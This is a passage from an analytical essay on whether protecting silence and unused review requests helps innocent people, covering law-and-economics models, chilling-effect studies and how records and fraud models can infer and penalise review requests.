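| Guilty suspects convicted | 600 | 1,020 |
| Guilty suspects acquitted | 840 | 420 |
| Innocent suspects convicted | 0 | 15 |
| Innocent suspects acquitted | 480 | 465 |

So Bentham was wrong to think that the ban could not help innocent people who talk. But for the 15 innocent people it saves, the ban frees 420 more guilty ones, or 28 for each innocent person saved. A jury that requires 90 percent certainty treats convicting an innocent person as nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and by that measure the ban does about three times as much harm as good.

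Seidmann and Stein accept that the ban lowers social welfare in their basic model. They sketch another version in which the ban raises welfare, because it keeps people guilty of serious crimes from falsely confessing to minor ones. Juries can then believe minor offenders who confess.

The benefit to the innocent also depends on how strong the other evidence is. In the example, if fewer than about 69 percent of the suspects were guilty, the jury would acquit all the innocent ones with or without the ban. If more than about 77 percent were guilty, the jury would convict a silent suspect even if the witness hesitated, so guilty suspects would have no reason to use the right.

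### When the truth is hard to prove

The example assumes that evidence never contradicts a true story. But people misremember dates, and honest witnesses perform badly under questioning. In *The Benefits of a Right to Silence for the Innocent*, Leshem (2009) drops this assumption and finds that some innocent suspects do better by staying silent themselves.

In his model, the jury sees two kinds of evidence. Direct evidence, such as an object found at the scene, is about the crime and comes up at trial whatever the suspect does. Indirect evidence is about the truth of her statement, so it exists only if she makes one. Both kinds favour the innocent on average, but either can mislead.

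In an invented example, an innocent woman with a poor memory has an 80 percent chance that the direct evidence will not incriminate her, but only a 60 percent chance that her account will check out. For a guilty suspect, the chances are 60 and 30 percent. If the jury treats silence as guilt, both talk, and the jury acquits those whose stories check out, so the innocent woman goes free 60 percent of the time. If the jury may not convict a silent suspect without incriminating evidence, both stay silent, and the innocent woman's chance of acquittal rises to 80 percent. The guilty suspect's chance rises even more, from 30 to 60 percent.

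Leshem also finds that, as in the earlier model, innocent people who speak can benefit indirectly. When the reward for confessing is large, the ban helps partly by reducing true confessions. Guilty suspects who would otherwise have confessed or lied stay silent instead, so fewer lies are mixed in with honest accounts.

Seidmann had by then extended the original model in *The Effects of a Right to Silence* (2005). According to Leshem, Seidmann pointed out that a jury with the same goals as society does worse under the ban, because it must ignore information that would make its verdicts more accurate. Leshem reaches the same conclusion in his own model, so he defends the right as extra protection against wrongful conviction, for people who value that protection enough to accept more wrongful acquittals.

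### What suspects actually do

Bibas (2003), a former federal prosecutor, attacks the theory most directly in *The Right to Remain Silent Helps Only the Guilty*. He notes that 80 to 90 percent of American suspects talk to the police despite their right to silence. In one study of 173 interrogations, about 42 percent of suspects incriminated themselves, and 46 percent denied guilt or said nothing incriminating. Unless the police are questioning huge numbers of innocent people, many guilty suspects must be lying despite the ban.

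Bibas thinks guilty suspects have good reason to talk to the police rather than stay silent. Only about 6 percent of felony defendants go to trial, and about 1 percent are acquitted there. A suspect who lies well may leave the police station that day, while one who says nothing confirms what the police already suspect. Even if a jury can't hold his silence against him, the detectives who decide whether to keep investigating him still can.

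Seidmann and Stein knew that few suspects stay silent. They explained this by arguing that guilty people underestimate the remote danger that someone will disprove a lie at trial. That is plausible for some of them, but it is hard to reconcile with a model in which everyone predicts everyone else's behaviour correctly. Bibas adds that most of these people are experienced offenders who know how the system works.

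In the study of 173 interrogations, the police did not lock a single suspect into a false alibi, and both sides cite this finding. Seidmann and Stein take it as a sign that the right to silence discourages false stories, while Bibas takes it as a sign that lies seldom end up hurting the people who tell them. Many lies, such as "I've never seen that guy before," are too vague to disprove. The finding cannot show which interpretation is right, because nobody knows how many of the 79 people who said nothing incriminating were lying.

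Better evidence comes from England, which changed its law to let courts draw some inferences from silence. The theory predicts that when silence becomes risky, suspects will switch to denials rather than confess more often. Researchers examined interrogations at the same eight police stations before and after the change. Seidmann and Stein report that the share of suspects who answered no questions fell from 10 to 6 percent, and the share who refused some questions fell from 13 to 10 percent. The confession rate did not change significantly. Some officers said they were simply hearing more "flannel", meaning evasive talk.

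This fits the prediction well, although the study could not establish how many of the new stories were false, and other things may have changed over the same years. It also suggests that the effect is small. If four suspects in a hundred move from silence to denial, and 46 were already denying guilt, those four make up only 8 percent of all the suspects who deny it. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different countries. But jurors seem unlikely to become much more suspicious of everybody's story because of such a small change, even if they noticed it.

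Saul Kassin and Rebecca Norwick tested who gives up the right to silence in *Why People Waive Their Miranda Rights* (2004), whose title refers to the warnings that American police give suspects in custody. Their 72 participants were either guilty or innocent of a staged theft of $100. A man playing a detective asked each of them to waive the right and talk to him. Of the innocent participants, 81 percent agreed, compared with 36 percent of the guilty ones. Most of the innocent people who agreed said they did so because they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide. Innocent participants tended to agree even when the detective was openly hostile.

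The result supports the assumption, shared by Bentham and his critics, that innocent people want to talk, and the claim that guilty people are more inclined to stay silent. In this experiment 64 percent of the guilty and 19 percent of the innocent refused to talk, so refusal was evidence of guilt, with a likelihood ratio of more than 3. A ban would make a jury ignore that evidence. But the theft was staged, so participants did not risk prison or legal fees, and the guilty ones refused far more often than real suspects do.

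The participants' reasons are worrying in light of Leshem's model. People who think that innocence will protect them may talk without considering how well their story will check out. So some of the people who would gain most from silence may never choose it, however well the law protects them.

### Can jurors play their part?

Van Kessel, in *Quieting the Guilty and Acquitting the Innocent*, doubts the part of the theory about jurors. Seidmann and Stein had compared jurors to used-car buyers, who trust sellers less when owners of bad cars praise their cars as warmly as owners of good ones do. But a buyer can learn from driving the car for a year, while jurors usually decide one case and don't find out whether they were right. If fewer defendants tell stories, jurors cannot know whether this is because more guilty people are staying silent, more are pleading guilty, or the police are arresting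 fewer innocent people.

His other main objection is that the theory undermines itself, because the better the ban works, the more reliably silence indicates guilt and the harder it is for jurors to ignore. In the worked example, the jury knows that every silent suspect is guilty, yet it must acquit 840 of them. Seidmann and Stein assume that jurors either don't know about a suspect's silence at the police station or obey the instruction to disregard it. Only the second can hold for silence at trial, where everyone can see that the defendant has not testified. In Leshem's version, silence is easier for jurors to ignore because some silent suspects are innocent.

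Van Kessel also thinks that once stories become more believable, guilty suspects will go back to telling them. But in the model's example, the guilty still prefer silence even though every story the witness does not contradict leads to acquittal, because the best lie works 10 times in 24 and silence works 14 times. This result depends on lies being fairly likely to fail, which Bibas disputes.

Van Kessel points out that some lies may even help the innocent, because a false story that is discredited exposes the person who told it. This happens in the example when there is no ban: the witness contradicts 885 guilty suspects, and the jury convicts them all. A lie causes the harm that worries Seidmann and Stein only if it is convincing enough for jurors to mistake it for the truth.

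Stein (2008) defends the theory on empirical and methodological grounds in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, a reply to critics with the same main title as the original article. He maintains that criminals who fear exposure and don't want to confess will choose silence. He also argues that no other theory explains the Fifth Amendment cases coherently and completely. The theory fits the cases impressively in places, since it gives a reason for protecting silence at a criminal trial but not in a civil one. But a theory can fit court decisions without describing how suspects and jurors behave, and the benefit it predicts for innocent people depends on that behaviour.

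### From silent suspects to automated decisions

Whether the argument protects the use of a safeguard depends on whether a guilty person who gave it up could supply false evidence that passes for an honest person's. The same test applies to opt-outs, which withhold information, and review requests, which add it.

Seidmann and Stein's theory does not give a reason to protect passengers who decline a face scan, though there are other reasons to do so. They use the theory to explain why the law may penalise a driver for refusing a breath test. A drunk driver cannot change the reading by what he says, so making him take the test does not discredit sober drivers. An impostor at an airport is in much the same position. If officers penalised refusals, he would have to take the scan or stay away, and either way, honest passengers' scans would be as believable as before.

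It works better where software judges what people say about themselves. Suppose an insurer uses a program to score customers' written accounts of their accidents and lets them opt out. If the insurer treated opting out as suspicious, dishonest customers would submit polished accounts. The insurer would then learn to discount accounts without proof, which would hurt honest drivers who had no witness. Van Kessel's objection about learning has less force here because an insurer, unlike a juror, handles thousands of cases and sometimes discovers which were fraudulent.

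Even then, Seidmann and Stein would not support a ban. They limit their argument to criminal cases, where the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. In civil cases, they regard mistakes against either side as equally bad and would generally allow adverse inferences. Suppose their example stays the same except that the decision maker needs only 50 percent certainty and a quarter of the people it examines are guilty. The ban would still protect every innocent person, but about three guilty people would escape for each innocent person it saved, so it would do more harm than good if both mistakes are equally bad.

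One can object that the two mistakes do not count equally when an agency stops someone's housing benefit. A wrong payment costs the agency some money, while a claimant whose benefit is wrongly suspended may lose her home. In this example, the ban would be worth having if a wrong suspension were more than about three times as bad as a wrong payment. The case for the ban in benefits decisions therefore depends heavily on how much worse it is to deprive an honest claimant than to pay a dishonest one.

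#### If asking for a review carried a penalty

A guilty suspect who can no longer stay silent has to confess or lie. A fraudulent benefits claimant who fears that a review request will count against her has an easier option, which is to accept the suspension and not ask. Penalising requests would therefore not produce more false stories. It might even reduce them, though it could also deter honest claimants from asking.

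The theory gives a much better reason to protect people who do not ask for a review. Suppose the agency treated an unchallenged fraud flag as an admission. Claimants with a secret partner would then ask for reviews too, and many would say that a brother had used their address for his post. A reviewer might read that story a dozen times in a month before reaching a claimant whose brother really did register at her flat. A lease in his name at another address would still clear her. But if he had been sleeping on friends' sofas, she would have only her word, and the reviewer would have less reason to believe it because the agency's rule had led dishonest claimants to say the same thing.

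The same problem can arise within a review. If the reviewer asks for statements from a bank account the agency already knows about, the claimant can invent little. If he asks for records of all her accounts, she can leave one out, and her incomplete set may look like an honest person's complete one. Seidmann and Stein make a similar distinction for documents in criminal cases. They would protect people from having to produce papers when the government must rely on their honesty about what exists, but not when it already knows what it is looking for.

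The case for protecting innocent people with poor records does not depend on what liars would do. Leshem describes a model by Hugo Mialon (2005) in which some innocent defendants have no evidence to clear them, and a ban keeps the jury from treating that as proof of guilt. A claimant who has lost a year of bank statements is in the same position. She benefits if the reviewer must decide on the evidence he has, without treating the gap as evidence. Dishonest claimants who have hidden a year of statements benefit as well, so this protection also reduces accuracy somewhat.

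None of these models supports protecting the claimant from a penalty for requesting a review, since that penalty would not make anyone else's lies more convincing. The argument for protecting her has to be that honest people will otherwise give up reviews they would have won.

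## Do people give up safeguards because of how it might look?

Some honest people probably give up reviews they would have won because they fear that asking will make them look guilty. But people also fail to ask because nobody told them they could, because they expect no answer, or because the form is long and the sum is small. An agency that receives few requests cannot tell why from the number alone, and researchers have also found it hard to work out.

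### Fear of a mistake and fear of standing out

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people refrain from something lawful because they fear the consequences. Most American legal scholars still start from Schauer's account in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). Courts make mistakes, so a person who knows her conduct is lawful must still allow for the chance that a court will find otherwise. She may also have to pay for a defence even if she wins. The punishment she fears can be a fine or prison, but Schauer also includes the loss of a government benefit.

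Even a small perceived risk can be enough to stop someone from asking for a review. Suppose a claimant has been wrongly refused, and a review is worth €700 to her on average but takes time and worry she values at €300. She also thinks that asking might trigger an inspection of her other benefits, and that a mistaken finding there would cost her €5,000. She will not ask if she puts the chance of that loss above 8 percent, because 8 percent of €5,000 is €400, her expected gain from the review. The agency may never have opened such an inspection, but her decision depends on what she believes about the agency, and she has little information about how it responds to such requests.

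Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that Schauer's account assumes people calculate more than they do. He cites research showing that people seldom know the law and often do not weigh costs against benefits. He also cites a review of deterrence studies that found "modest to negligible" effects. In his view, a chilling effect is mainly conformity. People who are unsure how to act follow what others do and approve of, both to get things right and to avoid disapproval.

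The psychologist Muzafer Sherif demonstrated this tendency in the 1930s. He put people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but seemed to drift in the dark, and people on their own gave widely varying answers. When they answered aloud in groups of three, their answers converged, and they kept to the group's figure afterwards, even when alone again.

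The best remedy for the claimant depends on which of the two theories applies to her. If she fears a mistaken investigation, a credible promise that her request will not trigger one should help. If she mainly wonders whether people like her ask for reviews, that promise may do little, and it might help more if the letter said that thousands of claimants ask every year. Conformity seems to better explain the behavior of an airline passenger who knows she can decline the face scan but accepts it because everyone ahead of her did.

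One weakness of Penney's case against deterrence, though, is that much of the research he cites is about whether the threat of punishment stops people from committing crimes. Even if burglars ignore a small risk of prison, a tenant who depends on an agency for her rent may still avoid annoying it.

### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might make them look suspicious. Penney used the terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media to find 48 matching articles, including those on dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, more than 81 million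 in total.

Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19 percent. Such a comparison can mislead if traffic was already rising or falling, so Penney also used an interrupted time series, which fits one line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views = a + b × month + c × (0 before the disclosures, 1 after) + d × months since the disclosures

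In this equation, b is the trend before June 2013, c is the sudden change and d is the change in the trend. If people were frightened only briefly, c would be negative but traffic would soon recover, whereas a lasting effect would keep traffic down.

The article on Hamas distorted the first results because fighting in Gaza drove its views above 1.2 million in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in a typical month. Without that article, the sudden drop was 24 percent, and traffic to the remaining articles went from growing by about 41,000 views a month to shrinking by about 26,000 a month.

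Traffic to the whole English-language Wikipedia also fell in June 2013, by 15 percent, which leaves perhaps ten percentage points that the disclosures could explain. Surveillance could affect every reader, so Penney had no true control group. He instead compared the 30 most privacy-sensitive terrorism articles with articles on domestic security agencies, which probably attract similar readers but are less likely to worry them. He first estimated a drop of 26 percent for the terrorism articles and 19 percent for the security ones, a modest difference. After he corrected for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, the estimates were 25 and 7 percent. Traffic to articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and port authorities, fell by only about 2 percent.

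The contrast is good evidence that something put people off terrorism articles in particular, but it may not have been surveillance alone. Any interest in terrorism aroused by the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 would have faded by the summer anyway. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He treats this as a notable sign of avoidance, but it is below the scale's midpoint of 3.

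Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had already used the same government keyword list to study Google searches. Penney reports that they found searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5 percent after the disclosures. Penney's own figure is larger, at ten points, but the two measures are not the same.

Neither figure applies directly to review requests. A claimant who does not ask for a review may lose her rent money, far more than a reader loses by skipping an encyclopedia article, so she should be harder to deter. But she also has to put her name on the request and send it to the people whose opinion she fears, while a Wikipedia reader is one of millions and may doubt that anybody is watching.

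Some scholars doubt that anyone can measure chilling effects properly. Schauer himself called the behavioural assumptions behind the theory "most likely unprovable". The privacy scholar Daniel Solove pointed out that nobody can know for certain what people would have said if the government had acted differently. If courts accept people's word that they held back, anyone can make that claim, but if courts demand better evidence, people often won't be able to produce it.

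American courts have tended to be sceptical of claims based on fear alone. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the army's surveillance of civilians because the people suing alleged only a "subjective 'chill'" and no specific harm, present or threatened. A similar claim about safeguards would be hard to bring, because the people most affected by fear never use them. A claimant too frightened to ask for a review has no hostile reviewer or delayed payment to complain about.

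### Accusations sent by machines

Copyright notices are closer to the claimant's situation, since software often generates them against a particular person, who can contest the accusation. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner can notify a platform that a user has posted infringing material, and the platform will usually remove it. Automated systems send huge numbers of these notices. The user can answer with a counter-notice, in which she must give her name and address, swear under penalty of perjury that she believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake, and accept that the owner may sue her in federal court.

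Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, surveyed 1,212 American internet users in March 2014 about several imagined situations, including receiving a legal notice of this kind. Seventy-five percent said a personal notice about something they had done online would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics. Sixty-two percent said the same about government surveillance, and 39 percent about a vaguely worded law against cyberbullying.

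He also asked how people would respond to a notice they believed was wrong. Women and younger people were less likely than others to say they would resist or defend themselves, and more likely to say they would hold back generally. Some respondents said they would become more cautious just because someone in their social network had received a notice, so a single accusation may discourage people who were never accused.

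The ranking of the situations fits Schauer's theory rather well. A letter that names you and threatens legal action makes punishment seem more likely than a general law does, and it had the largest effect. Penney could reply that such a letter also makes it very clear what other people expect of you. The survey can't show which theory is right, because both predict that a personal threat will have a larger effect than a general one.

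A larger difficulty is that the respondents were predicting their own behaviour. Penney acknowledges that imagined scenarios have limitations, though privacy researchers use them widely. People may underestimate how angry a false accusation would make them, or overestimate their courage. Studies of online privacy have repeatedly found that people's stated concerns do not match what they do.

Penney (2019), in *Privacy and Legal Automation*, surveyed more than 1,000 people and examined 500 blogs and 500 Twitter accounts that had received copyright notices. He concluded that notices probably discourage women and economically disadvantaged people more than others. In an interview with Lumen, the database that supplied the notices for his research, he explained that this survey also relied on scenarios similar to receiving a notice. Participants were therefore not describing how they had dealt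 with real accusations.

The same article also reports that telling people about their rights can reduce the chilling effect. The finding shows why fear and ignorance are hard to separate. A claimant may be afraid to ask for a review because she does not know whether the agency is allowed to reopen her other benefits. A survey could count her as either afraid or uninformed.

#### What people did after receiving a notice

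In *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, Matias, Mou and colleagues (2020) avoided the problem of self-report by looking at behaviour. They collected more than five million tweets from 9,818 accounts that had received takedown notices in early 2020. On average, people tweeted less often after a notice than before it.

This study also compares activity before and after a notice, which makes it hard to tell how much of the decline the notice caused. People who post a lot in a given week are more likely to post something that attracts a notice that week, and their activity would probably have fallen back towards its usual level even without one. A comparison with equally busy accounts that happened not to receive a notice would help to rule this out. Some of the decline may also be what the law intends, if people stopped posting pirated clips. Under Schauer's theory,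 deterrence is a chilling effect only when it discourages lawful behaviour.

Penney worked on all of these studies except the one by Marthews and Tucker. The results are therefore less independent of each other than the number of studies would suggest, though that is no reason to distrust them.

#### Why so few people send counter-notices

Counter-notices are rare. Techdirt's *DMCA's Notice And Takedown Procedure Is A Total Mess* quotes figures from a think tank that favours strong copyright enforcement. In six months of 2013, the American film industry sent 25 million notices and the platforms received eight counter-notices. In the second half of 2015, Twitter received 35,000 notices and 121 counter-notices, about one for every 290 notices.

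The think tank took these numbers as proof that mistakes are rare. Automattic (2017), the company behind the blogging service WordPress.com, drew the opposite conclusion from its own low numbers, because it believes that users with a good defense stay silent for fear of an expensive lawsuit, even one they would win. An agency could face the same dispute over its fraud flags if officials cited the lack of review requests as evidence that the software is accurate.

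Evidence on the notices themselves counts against the think tank's argument. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield (2017), examined a random sample of takedown requests. According to a summary by Stanford's WILMap, in 4.2 percent of the requests the work that the owner described did not match the material at all. Representatives of the singer Usher, for instance, had targeted a site hosting "The Fall of the House of Usher". If Twitter's notices had contained such mismatches at the same rate, there would have been about 1,470 in those six months, twelve times the number of counter-notices. Twitter's notices may have been more accurate than the sample, but they would need to have been far more accurate for the 121 counter-notices to cover all the errors.

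The errors show that people leave mistakes uncontested, but not that fear is the reason. Some users may never have seen the notice, and others may not have cared about an old post. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield interviewed or surveyed more than three dozen platforms and copyright owners about how the system works, but according to a critique published by Nova Southeastern University, they interviewed no one who had received a notice or sent a counter-notice. Automattic's explanation is plausible, since the counter-notice form practically invites a lawsuit, but it is also a company's view of its users, and the evidence does not include the users who could best confirm it.

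### People who did not know, or did not expect an answer

People also leave decisions uncontested for reasons other than fear. In Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 245 had chosen not to appeal a moderation decision. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports that some of the 245 did not know how to appeal and others did not expect a reply.

It was reasonable to expect no reply, since some of the people who did appeal told Myers West that the platform never answered or that they could not reach a human being. A person who decides not to appeal after hearing this from friends has made a fair estimate of her chances, though she may look apathetic to the platform.

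Nearly half of the users in Myers West's survey appealed, more than a hundred times the rate for copyright notices on Twitter. Fear of a lawsuit could explain part of the gap, because an ordinary appeal against a removed post does not expose the user to one. But people who answer a survey about content moderation probably care about it more than most, and the two groups had lost different kinds of material, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to fear.

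Lack of information can stop even people who are determined to fight. Lyons and colleagues describe teachers in Houston, some of whom had lost their jobs partly because of a statistical measure of their pupils' progress. Twelve teachers and their union went to court, arguing that they could not meaningfully challenge the scores while the company behind the software kept its method secret. These teachers were clearly not afraid to be seen objecting, though their union's support probably helped.

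### How much of the silence fear can explain

None of these studies asked benefit claimants, workers or job applicants why they had not contested an automated decision. The most direct evidence on an automated system comes from the Algorithmic Justice League's airport survey. In it, 35 passengers had felt uncomfortable asking to opt out or had feared the consequences. They were 20 percent of those who did not ask, but 81 percent of the 43 who apparently knew about the option and had a chance to use it.

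So fear was a minor reason among all the passengers who stayed silent, but by far the most common one among those in a position to speak. Neither percentage would apply to ordinary passengers, because the sample came from a campaign against face scans and "uncomfortable" covers shyness as well as fear of a penalty. The pattern may well apply to them, though, because people who don't know they have a right can't be afraid to use it.

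Suppose a benefits agency wrongly flags 100 claimants, and 60 of them know they can ask for a review. Of those 60, 30 think it is worth the trouble. Ten of the 30 don't ask because they fear looking guilty, so only 20 ask.

| Change at the agency | Claimants who ask |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Nobody is afraid | 30 |
| Everybody knows about the review | 33 |
| Both | 50 |

Of the 80 people who did not ask, 10, or one in eight, stayed silent out of fear, so an official could fairly call fear a small part of the problem. It would be equally accurate to say that fear cut the number of requests by a third, from 30 to 20, and that removing it would increase them by half. A claim that fear explains a certain share of non-use therefore means little unless readers know which people are being counted.

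The table assumes that people who newly learn about the review are as likely to be afraid as those who already knew about it. They might be more likely to be afraid if the letter explains the right in the same forbidding language it uses to announce the suspension. Penney's finding that information about rights reduces the chilling effect suggests that a better letter would make people less afraid, although his evidence concerns copyright notices.

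People may also leave fear out of the reasons they give. A claimant who tells a researcher that asking "wasn't worth it" may have been thinking of the six-week wait, or she may have worried about how the caseworker would react. Others may say they were afraid because it sounds better than admitting they never opened the letter. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger.

The 10 frightened claimants are important because they have overcome the other obstacles. They know about the review and think they could win it. If they are right about their chances, the agency loses requests that would have corrected its mistakes. And since all 10 are innocent, their absence makes the remaining requests look a little more suspicious.

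## Can a reviewer or a model be made to ignore that someone asked?

An agency could try to reassure claimants who are afraid to request a review by promising that its reviewers will disregard the request. The closest evidence on whether people can keep such a promise comes from mock-jury studies, in which participants read or watch a trial and give a verdict while researchers vary one detail. Psychologists have used these studies to test the instruction that the U.S. Supreme Court required in *Carter v. Kentucky*, which tells jurors not to infer guilt from a defendant's silence.

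### Telling jurors to ignore silence

In *The Silence Penalty*, Bellin (2018) measured how a defendant's silence affects verdicts when jurors get no instruction to ignore it. Nearly 400 people read online about a man on trial for breaking into a shop and stealing jewellery. When he stayed silent, 76 percent voted to convict, compared with 62 percent when he testified, even though his testimony only repeated what an alibi witness said.

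Invoking the right to silence seems to count against suspects in a similar way before trial. Dolan (2025), in *New research uncovers 'Miranda penalty'*, reports an experiment by Megan Lawrence and colleagues in which 256 students played police officers. The students judged 47 percent of suspects guilty when the suspects talked and denied the crime, and 58 percent when the suspects invoked that right.

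A judge's instruction to disregard a defendant's silence does little to remove the penalty for it. In *The impact of a defendant not testifying*, Malik, Golding and Lippert (2018) gave 311 mock jurors a summary of a child rape trial. Some read that the defendant testified, and the rest read that he did not. Half of the second group also read an instruction from the judge that his silence had nothing to do with guilt.

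The odds of a guilty verdict were half as high when the defendant testified (odds ratio 0.50). If half the jurors would convict a silent defendant, a third would convict one who testified. His denial of any sexual contact may explain part of this difference, since the co-worker who testified in his place made no such denial. The instruction made jurors less angry with him but had no detectable effect on their verdicts. That comparison probably involved only about 200 people, so it could easily have missed a ten-point drop in the percentage who voted to convict.

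In *The effect of judicial instructions on jury consideration of defendant's refusal*, Zdrok found that mock jurors convicted more often when the judge told them to disregard the defendant's silence. Her participants were 179 people from unused jury panels at courts, and they watched a two-hour version of an actual trial. Stronger wording did not steadily increase the effect. People may resent being told what they can consider, or trying not to think about something may keep it in mind.

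Bellin cites another experiment in which the instruction made no difference. He also describes one by David Shaffer and Thomas Case (1982), who told jurors not to hold a defendant's use of the Fifth Amendment against him. Two-thirds of the juries that reached a verdict on a defendant who had used it still convicted, while no jury convicted a defendant who answered every question. Every jury in that comparison received the instruction or had no need of it, so the experiment cannot show whether the instruction helped a little. Overall, the evidence gives an agency no good reason to expect a sentence in its staff manual to stop reviewers from holding requests against people.

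#### When instructions work better

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Telling jurors to disregard evidence they had already heard did not fully remove its effect, and verdicts still moved toward whichever side it favoured, prosecution or defence. Jurors complied better when the judge explained why they should ignore the evidence.

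Whether people disregard information seems to depend on the reason they are given. In a 1997 experiment, mock jurors disregarded evidence when the judge called it unreliable but not when he excluded it on a legal technicality. If an agency's data show that innocent and fraudulent claimants request reviews at about the same rate, it can persuasively tell its reviewers that a request isn't evidence either way. If fraudulent claimants ask twice as often, the agency has to tell its reviewers to ignore real evidence for the sake of policy, which is the kind of reason jurors resist most.

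Jurors also find unusual evidence harder to ignore than ordinary evidence. If this applies to reviewers, a request is hardest to ignore at an agency where few people make one.

A reviewer can seldom ignore a request completely, because it is the reason she has the file, so she has to use it for one purpose and not for another. American jurors have the same difficulty with a defendant's earlier convictions, which they may use to judge his truthfulness but not to decide that he is the type to commit crimes. Bellin told some of his jurors to follow this rule. They convicted 82 percent of the time after hearing of an earlier robbery and 73 percent after hearing of a fraud, though fraud is better evidence of dishonesty. With 100 jurors in each group, the gap could be due to chance, but several older studies that Bellin reviews found the same pattern.

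Professional training may not help much either. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) describe an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. When the precedent supported conviction, all the judges given the unsympathetic defendant upheld the conviction, but only 40 percent of those given the sympathetic one did. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. The percentages are rough because the 31 judges were split among four versions of the case, and Posner and Saran note that a defendant's remorse might have had some legal relevance.

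### What remains after the agency deletes the request

With software, an agency has an option that courts lack with jurors. Before it trains a fraud model on old files, it can delete the field that records whether the claimant asked for a review. But the request will have changed other parts of the file, and these can serve as proxies:

- **Number of contacts.** A claimant who challenges a decision phones, writes and sends papers, while one who accepts it may never get in touch.
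- **Time to decision.** If reviews take six weeks, a long gap between the flag and the final decision suggests that there was one.
- **Change of case handler.** A second official's code appears in the file because somebody new had to look at it.
- **Free-text notes.** An entry such as "says brother never lived there" gives the request away without using the word "review".
- **A missing face scan.** At an airport, a blank where other passengers have a match score may mean that this one declined, or that the camera was broken.

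Suppose 200 of 1,000 claimants asked for a review, and a new handler's code appears in 180 of their files and in 40 of the other 800. A model that infers a request from the code would be right 82 percent of the time (180 of 220). If the agency also deletes the code, the model can still use the number of contacts and the time to decision together to infer a request.

Deleting every trace of the request would remove useful information too. The note about the brother may also record that the claimant produced his lease, which is the best evidence in her favour.

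Automatic redaction tends to leave traces as well. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) told two language models to ignore the race and gender of people in various cases. The models could send a redacted version of a case to a fresh copy of themselves. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's gender outright in its redacted versions, but it left a gendered pronoun in a third of them. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B left a gendered pronoun in 78 percent of its versions.

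### How records can show a risk that does not exist

A proxy for the request hurts claimants if the agency's records link requests to fraud. Reviews uncover a larger share of fraud than ordinary checks do, so the records can show this link even if claimants who request a review are no more likely to commit fraud than those who don't.

In the earlier example, reviews detect 90 percent of fraud and ordinary checks detect 30 percent. Suppose that 10 percent of claimants are fraudulent, both among the 2,000 who asked for a review and among the 8,000 who did not.

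| | Asked for a review | Did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Actually fraudulent | 200 (10%) | 800 (10%) |
| Frauds the agency finds | 180 | 240 |
| Fraud rate in the records | 9% | 3% |

A model trained on these records will rate people who ask as three times as risky. More data won't correct this, because even a million files with the same flaw would only make that estimate more precise. The usual check, testing the model on records kept out of its training, won't reveal the problem either, since those records have the same flaw. An auditor who reopened the 180 cases would also miss it, because every one was a real fraud.

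The error can also grow. If the agency uses the model to decide whom to investigate, it may move staff from ordinary checks to people who have asked for reviews in the past. If ordinary checks then catch only 20 percent of fraud, the recorded rates become 9 percent for people who asked and 2 percent for everyone else. Those who asked then falsely appear four and a half times as risky, up from three times. Human suspicion can start the same process. In the experiment Dolan reports, participants said how they would divide ten hours of investigation, and they gave more time to suspects who had stayed silent or invoked their rights.

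Records can also err in the opposite direction. If an agency counts every unchallenged flag as a proven fraud, claimants who did not ask for a review will look worse than they are, and the model will learn to associate not asking with fraud.

An agency that knew both detection rates could correct its figures by dividing 9 percent by 0.9 and 3 percent by 0.3, which gives 10 percent in each case. But agencies do not normally know how much fraud their ordinary checks miss.

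### Testing for hidden use of a request

#### Running the same file twice

The most direct test is to give a model the same file with and without the request and compare the scores. Christian and Mazor point out that this can reveal bias in a single decision by a language model, which is impossible with a person. A reviewer who has read about a request cannot reread the file as if she didn't know about it. To test people, an agency would have to give matched files to different reviewers and compare their average scores.

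A test that changes only the field recording the request will miss the proxies. For example, a model that relies on the change of case handler will give both versions of the file the same score and pass. Changing the proxies as well requires guessing what the file would have looked like if the claimant had never asked.

A test can also fail by changing too much at once. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 language models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, the verdict stayed the same in 68 to 86 percent of comparisons. For 15 of the 20 models, the statement made verdicts harsher on average. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave a harsher verdict with the statement 14 percent of the time and a milder one 8 percent of the time. The comparison cannot separate the effect of speaking from the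 effect of what the defendant said. Similarly, an agency that added both a request and a lease to a file could not tell which one had changed the decision.

Some changes may also be random, because a language model can give different answers to identical files. The tester should run each version several times. Averages can mislead too, because a model may appear unaffected by the request if the request raises some scores and lowers others.

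#### Predicting the request from the remaining data

The agency can look for proxies by deleting the request from each file and training a second model to predict, from the remaining data, who made one. If the predictions are much better than chance, the files still contain information about who made a request.

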